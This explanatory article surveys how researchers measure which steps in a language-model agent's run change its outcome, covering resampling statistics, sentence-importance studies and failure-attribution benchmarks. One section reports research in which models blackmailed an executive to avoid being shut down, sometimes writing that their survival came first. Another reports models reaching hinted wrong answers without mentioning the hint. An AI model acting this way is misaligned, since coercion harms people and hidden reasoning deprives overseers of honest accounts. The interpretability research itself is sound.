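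## Which steps in a language-model agent's run changed the outcome?

A language-model agent writes down much of what happens between an observation and an action. Its run is a text containing its reasoning, its tool calls (such as a command to open a file) and their results. Researchers can therefore change an intermediate step by editing the text instead of the model's activations. The outcome is often just success or failure, such as whether a repaired program passes its tests, so the expected return is the probability of success.

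The model chooses its words partly at random, so the same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. If researchers alter a single run and the outcome changes, the change could be due to chance, so they have to compare many runs.

### Resampling from a chosen step

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug. In step 6 it concludes that the fault is in the date parser, and the run later fails. To test whether this conclusion mattered, a researcher generates two groups of continuations. In one group, the researcher keeps the original step 6 and the agent continues from step 7. In the other, the agent writes a new step 6, and the researcher keeps only the continuations in which it reaches a different conclusion. Both groups share all the text before step 6, so nothing in that text can confound the comparison.

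Say that 40 of 100 continuations succeed with the parser conclusion and 55 of 100 succeed with a different one. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 1 to 29 points. With 20 continuations per group and the same success rates, it would run from −16 to 46 points, which is too wide to be useful.

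Smaller effects take far more continuations to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%, the researcher needs almost 400 continuations per group. Neighbouring steps can share continuations, since those that keep step 6 also show what happens when the agent redraws step 7. Even so, testing every step of a 50-step run would take about 20,000 continuations. If no step had any effect, two or three would still appear significant at the 95% level.

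The estimate also depends on whether the researcher discards continuations that repeat the original conclusion. Suppose the agent blames the parser again in 80% of its new attempts at step 6. If the researcher keeps every attempt, the success rate before step 6 is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 55% = 43%, only 3 points higher than after it. This 3-point difference is the step's advantage with its sign reversed. Discarding the repeats gives 55% − 40% = 15 points, which is the difference between the conclusion and its alternatives.

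### Why early steps can look guilty

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) resamples one step at a time, lets the agent continue, and compares the results with the recorded run. This comparison can make a harmless early step look important, because resampling it also resamples every later step.

For example, a support agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund and then carries out its decision. It wrongly decides to refund 30% of the time, whatever happens in the lookup. In the recorded run, it gave a wrong refund:

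| Step | Wrong refunds if the step is redrawn | Wrong refunds if the step is kept |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 30% |
| Decide to refund | 30% | 100% |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 100% |

Redrawing the lookup seems to prevent 70% of wrong refunds, but only because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore blames the last step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, which here is the decision. Comparing the table's two columns also identifies the decision and gives the lookup an effect of zero.

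The step that Shah's rule identifies as the cause can depend on the number of samples. If a later step has a 2% chance of stopping the refund, a small experiment will probably miss that effect, and the rule will pick the decision instead. With a large experiment, it will pick the later step. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes and demonstrated it with mocked tools. The software can also compute Shapley values for failures that require two mistakes together. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps, their values were 0.44 and 0.45.

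### Which sentences change the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled this reasoning sentence by sentence. They chose ten difficult maths problems that their main model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and they generated 100 continuations for each sentence tested.

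They define the importance of a sentence S as

D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced by a sentence with a different meaning) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0 when they are identical and about 0.046 for the success rates of 55% and 40% in the bug example. It is never negative, so a helpful sentence and a harmful one can have the same importance. To decide whether a replacement differs in meaning, the researchers use another network that turns sentences into vectors and measures their similarity.

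Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that reversed an earlier step, had higher importance than sentences that recalled facts or performed calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, ranked calculations highest. The two results are compatible because a plan can largely determine which calculations follow, but a model interrupted after stating a plan cannot carry it out.

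In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits each and gets 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model starts converting the number to decimal. Its accuracy rises sharply at this point when measured over full continuations, but not when it is forced to answer immediately.

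Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. This method measures something closer to a direct effect, while resampling measures a total effect. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Given that difference, a weak correlation is understandable, but it also means that neither measure does much to confirm the other.

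### Deleted ideas can return

A researcher could also delete a sentence and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the sentence may have been unimportant, or the model may have restated the idea a few lines later. Plain resampling has the same ambiguity.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses it by resampling the text each time the idea returns. The researchers tested four models in a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. With plain resampling, all kinds of sentences had similar importance. When the researchers used only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were more important than the others.

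Restricting the comparison in this way could introduce selection bias. An agent that quickly settles on a polite appeal is unlikely to mention blackmail again, so the continuations without the idea may be those in which the agent had already moved away from blackmail for other reasons.

The researchers also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences they wrote by hand or took from other models or runs had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model generated at that point, and that the researchers chose for their intended meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. About a quarter of the handwritten or borrowed sentences had no effect on the reasoning around them, compared with 11% of the model's own.

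Macar and colleagues conclude that inserting foreign text underestimates causal effects, because the model may ignore or correct it. This is plausible, but a larger effect is not necessarily a more accurate one, because a sentence the model generates to express doubt may also contain a new plan, which could add to the effect. Foreign text is still the right test for anyone who plans to insert a standard warning into an agent's reasoning.

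### Stated and unstated reasons

In the blackmail scenario, models sometimes wrote that their own survival came first. These statements were the easiest to remove, usually after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003. With two equally likely outcomes, an importance of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points.

This shows that the statements had little effect. The threat of shutdown may still have affected the model's choices, because the email announcing it was still in the input and the model could respond to it without mentioning survival. Removing the threat from the email would test its effect. Macar and colleagues also caution that their result is not definitive evidence about self-preservation.

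A model can also leave out a reason that affects its answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They chose 40 questions where the hint had worked and, for each, took reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied increasingly long parts of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the wrong answer more often as the copied part got longer, and the increase was usually gradual.

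The hint's influence therefore seems to accumulate through many small choices in the reasoning. But some of this rise would occur without any hint, because if we select reasoning that ends in a certain answer, that answer must become more likely towards the end. Reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a useful control. Stronger evidence for the hint's influence is that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often with the hint across the whole collection of answers.

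Correlations within the text can also mislead. In an experiment on screening job applicants, when the model's reasoning included a sentence saying that the answer was no, rejection followed 99% of the time. The sentence itself had very little causal effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

### Finding the faulty step from a log

Developers often have only the log of a failed run, which may involve several agents. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and step responsible. The decisive step is usually defined counterfactually, as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Many methods ask a language model, called a judge, to identify this step from the log, without ever making the correction to see whether the run would succeed.

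Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, contains failed multi-agent runs labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the first reported accuracies for identifying the decisive step as 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. *AgenTracer* later trained a model with 8 billion parameters on failures labelled through replay and deliberate errors. The model outperformed much larger models on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

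Higher accuracy at identifying the step where a run failed doesn't always mean a better understanding of the failure. Naagarajan and Streif studied simulated customer-service agents whose success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each failed run and checked after every change to the database whether the correct actions could still reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made the goal unreachable. In most of the others, the agent gave up, and the convention is to label the point where it did so. A rule that always picks the last step therefore matched the label 67% to 96% of the time, even though it ignores what happened in the run. On the failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule's accuracy fell to near chance.

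*Divergent Paths* (2026) tested whether the last step changed the outcome in simulated medical consultations. It cut each run just before the final diagnosis and resampled that diagnosis ten times. The outcome usually stayed the same, so the final step was rarely decisive. The earlier steps or the model's medical knowledge may have determined the outcome.

Creating failures deliberately can give a benchmark more reliable labels. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injects an error. This produced 12,326 failures with known labels. But an injected error may be easier to recognise than a natural one. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a classifier that read one turn at a time matched the language model GPT-4.1 overall on a benchmark with both kinds of error, because it did better than GPT-4.1 on injected errors and worse on natural ones.

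### Restarting a coding agent along its own run

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' labels with the results of restarting the agent partway through failed runs. The agent had 100 steps to repair a bug in real software. The researchers chose tasks that it solved in two to six of eight attempts, restored the computer's state at selected steps of 47 failed runs, and let the agent continue from there. They ran 15,576 continuations, about 331 per failed run.

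The success rate estimated at each step is the agent's value function. It starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at zero, so the changes between steps divide the whole loss among the steps. In 17 runs, at least half of the loss came at a single point. In the other 30, the loss was more gradual. The largest drop typically came about 28% of the way through the run, usually while the agent was reading files rather than editing them. In the runs that the researchers examined closely, it often came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis.

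Four leading language models then judged the same runs. At 66% of the steps they labelled, the measured success rate didn't drop, and only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator labelled, 5 showed no drop.

The figure of 7 in 188 partly reflects how hard it is to find the largest drop. In simulations based on the measured success rates, the full procedure found the exact step only 28% of the time. The measurements at the labelled steps are better evidence, although they used as few as 16 continuations on each side. With samples that small, a true fall from 50% to 40% would show up as no drop about a third of the time. Larger drops are harder to miss, and only 4 of the 95 distinct steps tested had a measured drop of 20 points or more. Many labels also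 came so late that the agent's chance of success was already almost zero.

Shen and colleagues estimate that restarting from the beginning once the measured values show a fresh attempt is clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%. Restarting at a judge's label would lower it by 3 to 8 points. This comparison favours the measured values because it assumes they never trigger a restart in a run that would have succeeded, while the judges' results include the losses from such restarts. In a more direct test, 39% of 240 actual restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had continued. Generating 331 continuations to decide whether to restart one run is impractical, but the results provide a reference for methods that need less computation.

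Other methods use replay to look for a repair. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and re-executes the rest to see whether the run then succeeds. *ToolAnchor* (2026) swaps one decision, executes the new action in the environment and lets the agent continue. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that resampling a tool call rescued about 15% of the groups in which every tool-using attempt had failed.

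A successful repair doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure. If the agent would succeed 20% of the time even with the original step, five new attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success, so the researcher also needs to run continuations that keep the original step.

### Changing what the agent sees

Researchers can also edit a tool result or another part of the history. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a log file was initially locked. The agent wrote its reasoning for each history, and the researchers then swapped the reasoning between them. In one test where the lock could change later, the agent with its own reasoning moved the file in 4 cases when it was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the file in 39 cases when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked.

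The lock therefore influenced the action mainly through the reasoning. In a version where the lock never changed, editing only the sentences that stated whether the file was locked changed the action in just one pair, probably because the rest of the reasoning still contained the original conclusion and plan. An experimenter who edited only those sentences could wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't matter.

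A statement's apparent source can matter as much as its content. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The paper also recommends substituting a placebo history of the same length to test whether the content matters or only the amount of text.

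Correcting an error in an agent's history doesn't undo the error's effects on the world. If an agent deleted a file, erasing that command from the text doesn't bring the file back, and the agent then finds the file missing with no record of why. Restoring the file as well lets us measure the deletion's total effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed several bugs in succession. The agents solved 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes.

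The effect of changing an object can also depend on the agent's plan. In a physics puzzle from *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), removing a deflector halfway through caused failure when the solution bounced a ball off it, but made no difference when the solution launched the ball directly. Shrinking another ball caused failure only when the solution used the direct launch.

### When a run cannot be replayed

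All of these comparisons require returning to an earlier point in the run. This is impossible with many live tools, since an agent can't unsend an email or make a website return yesterday's prices. Replacing the tools with simulations solves the problem only if the simulations respond realistically to actions the agent didn't take in the original run. Another difficulty is that hosted language models can produce different outputs from the same input, even when random word choice is switched off.

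Shen and colleagues reran the recorded commands and compared the resulting outputs and files with the originals. They rebuilt 74% of the runs they tried and excluded the rest, in which programs printed values that changed with each execution. Their results may therefore not apply to agents that work with less predictable software.

A restored state can also look identical to the original and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states in a simulation where tool calls fail at random. They used a fixed sequence of actions, without a language model. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The differences arose because the saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator, and saving it too removed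 them all.

The final score was the same in every case because the fixed procedure repeated failed calls, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. A counterfactual about one particular run requires an exact match because it has to keep the same chance events, but an average success rate doesn't if tool failures are equally likely in the restored runs.
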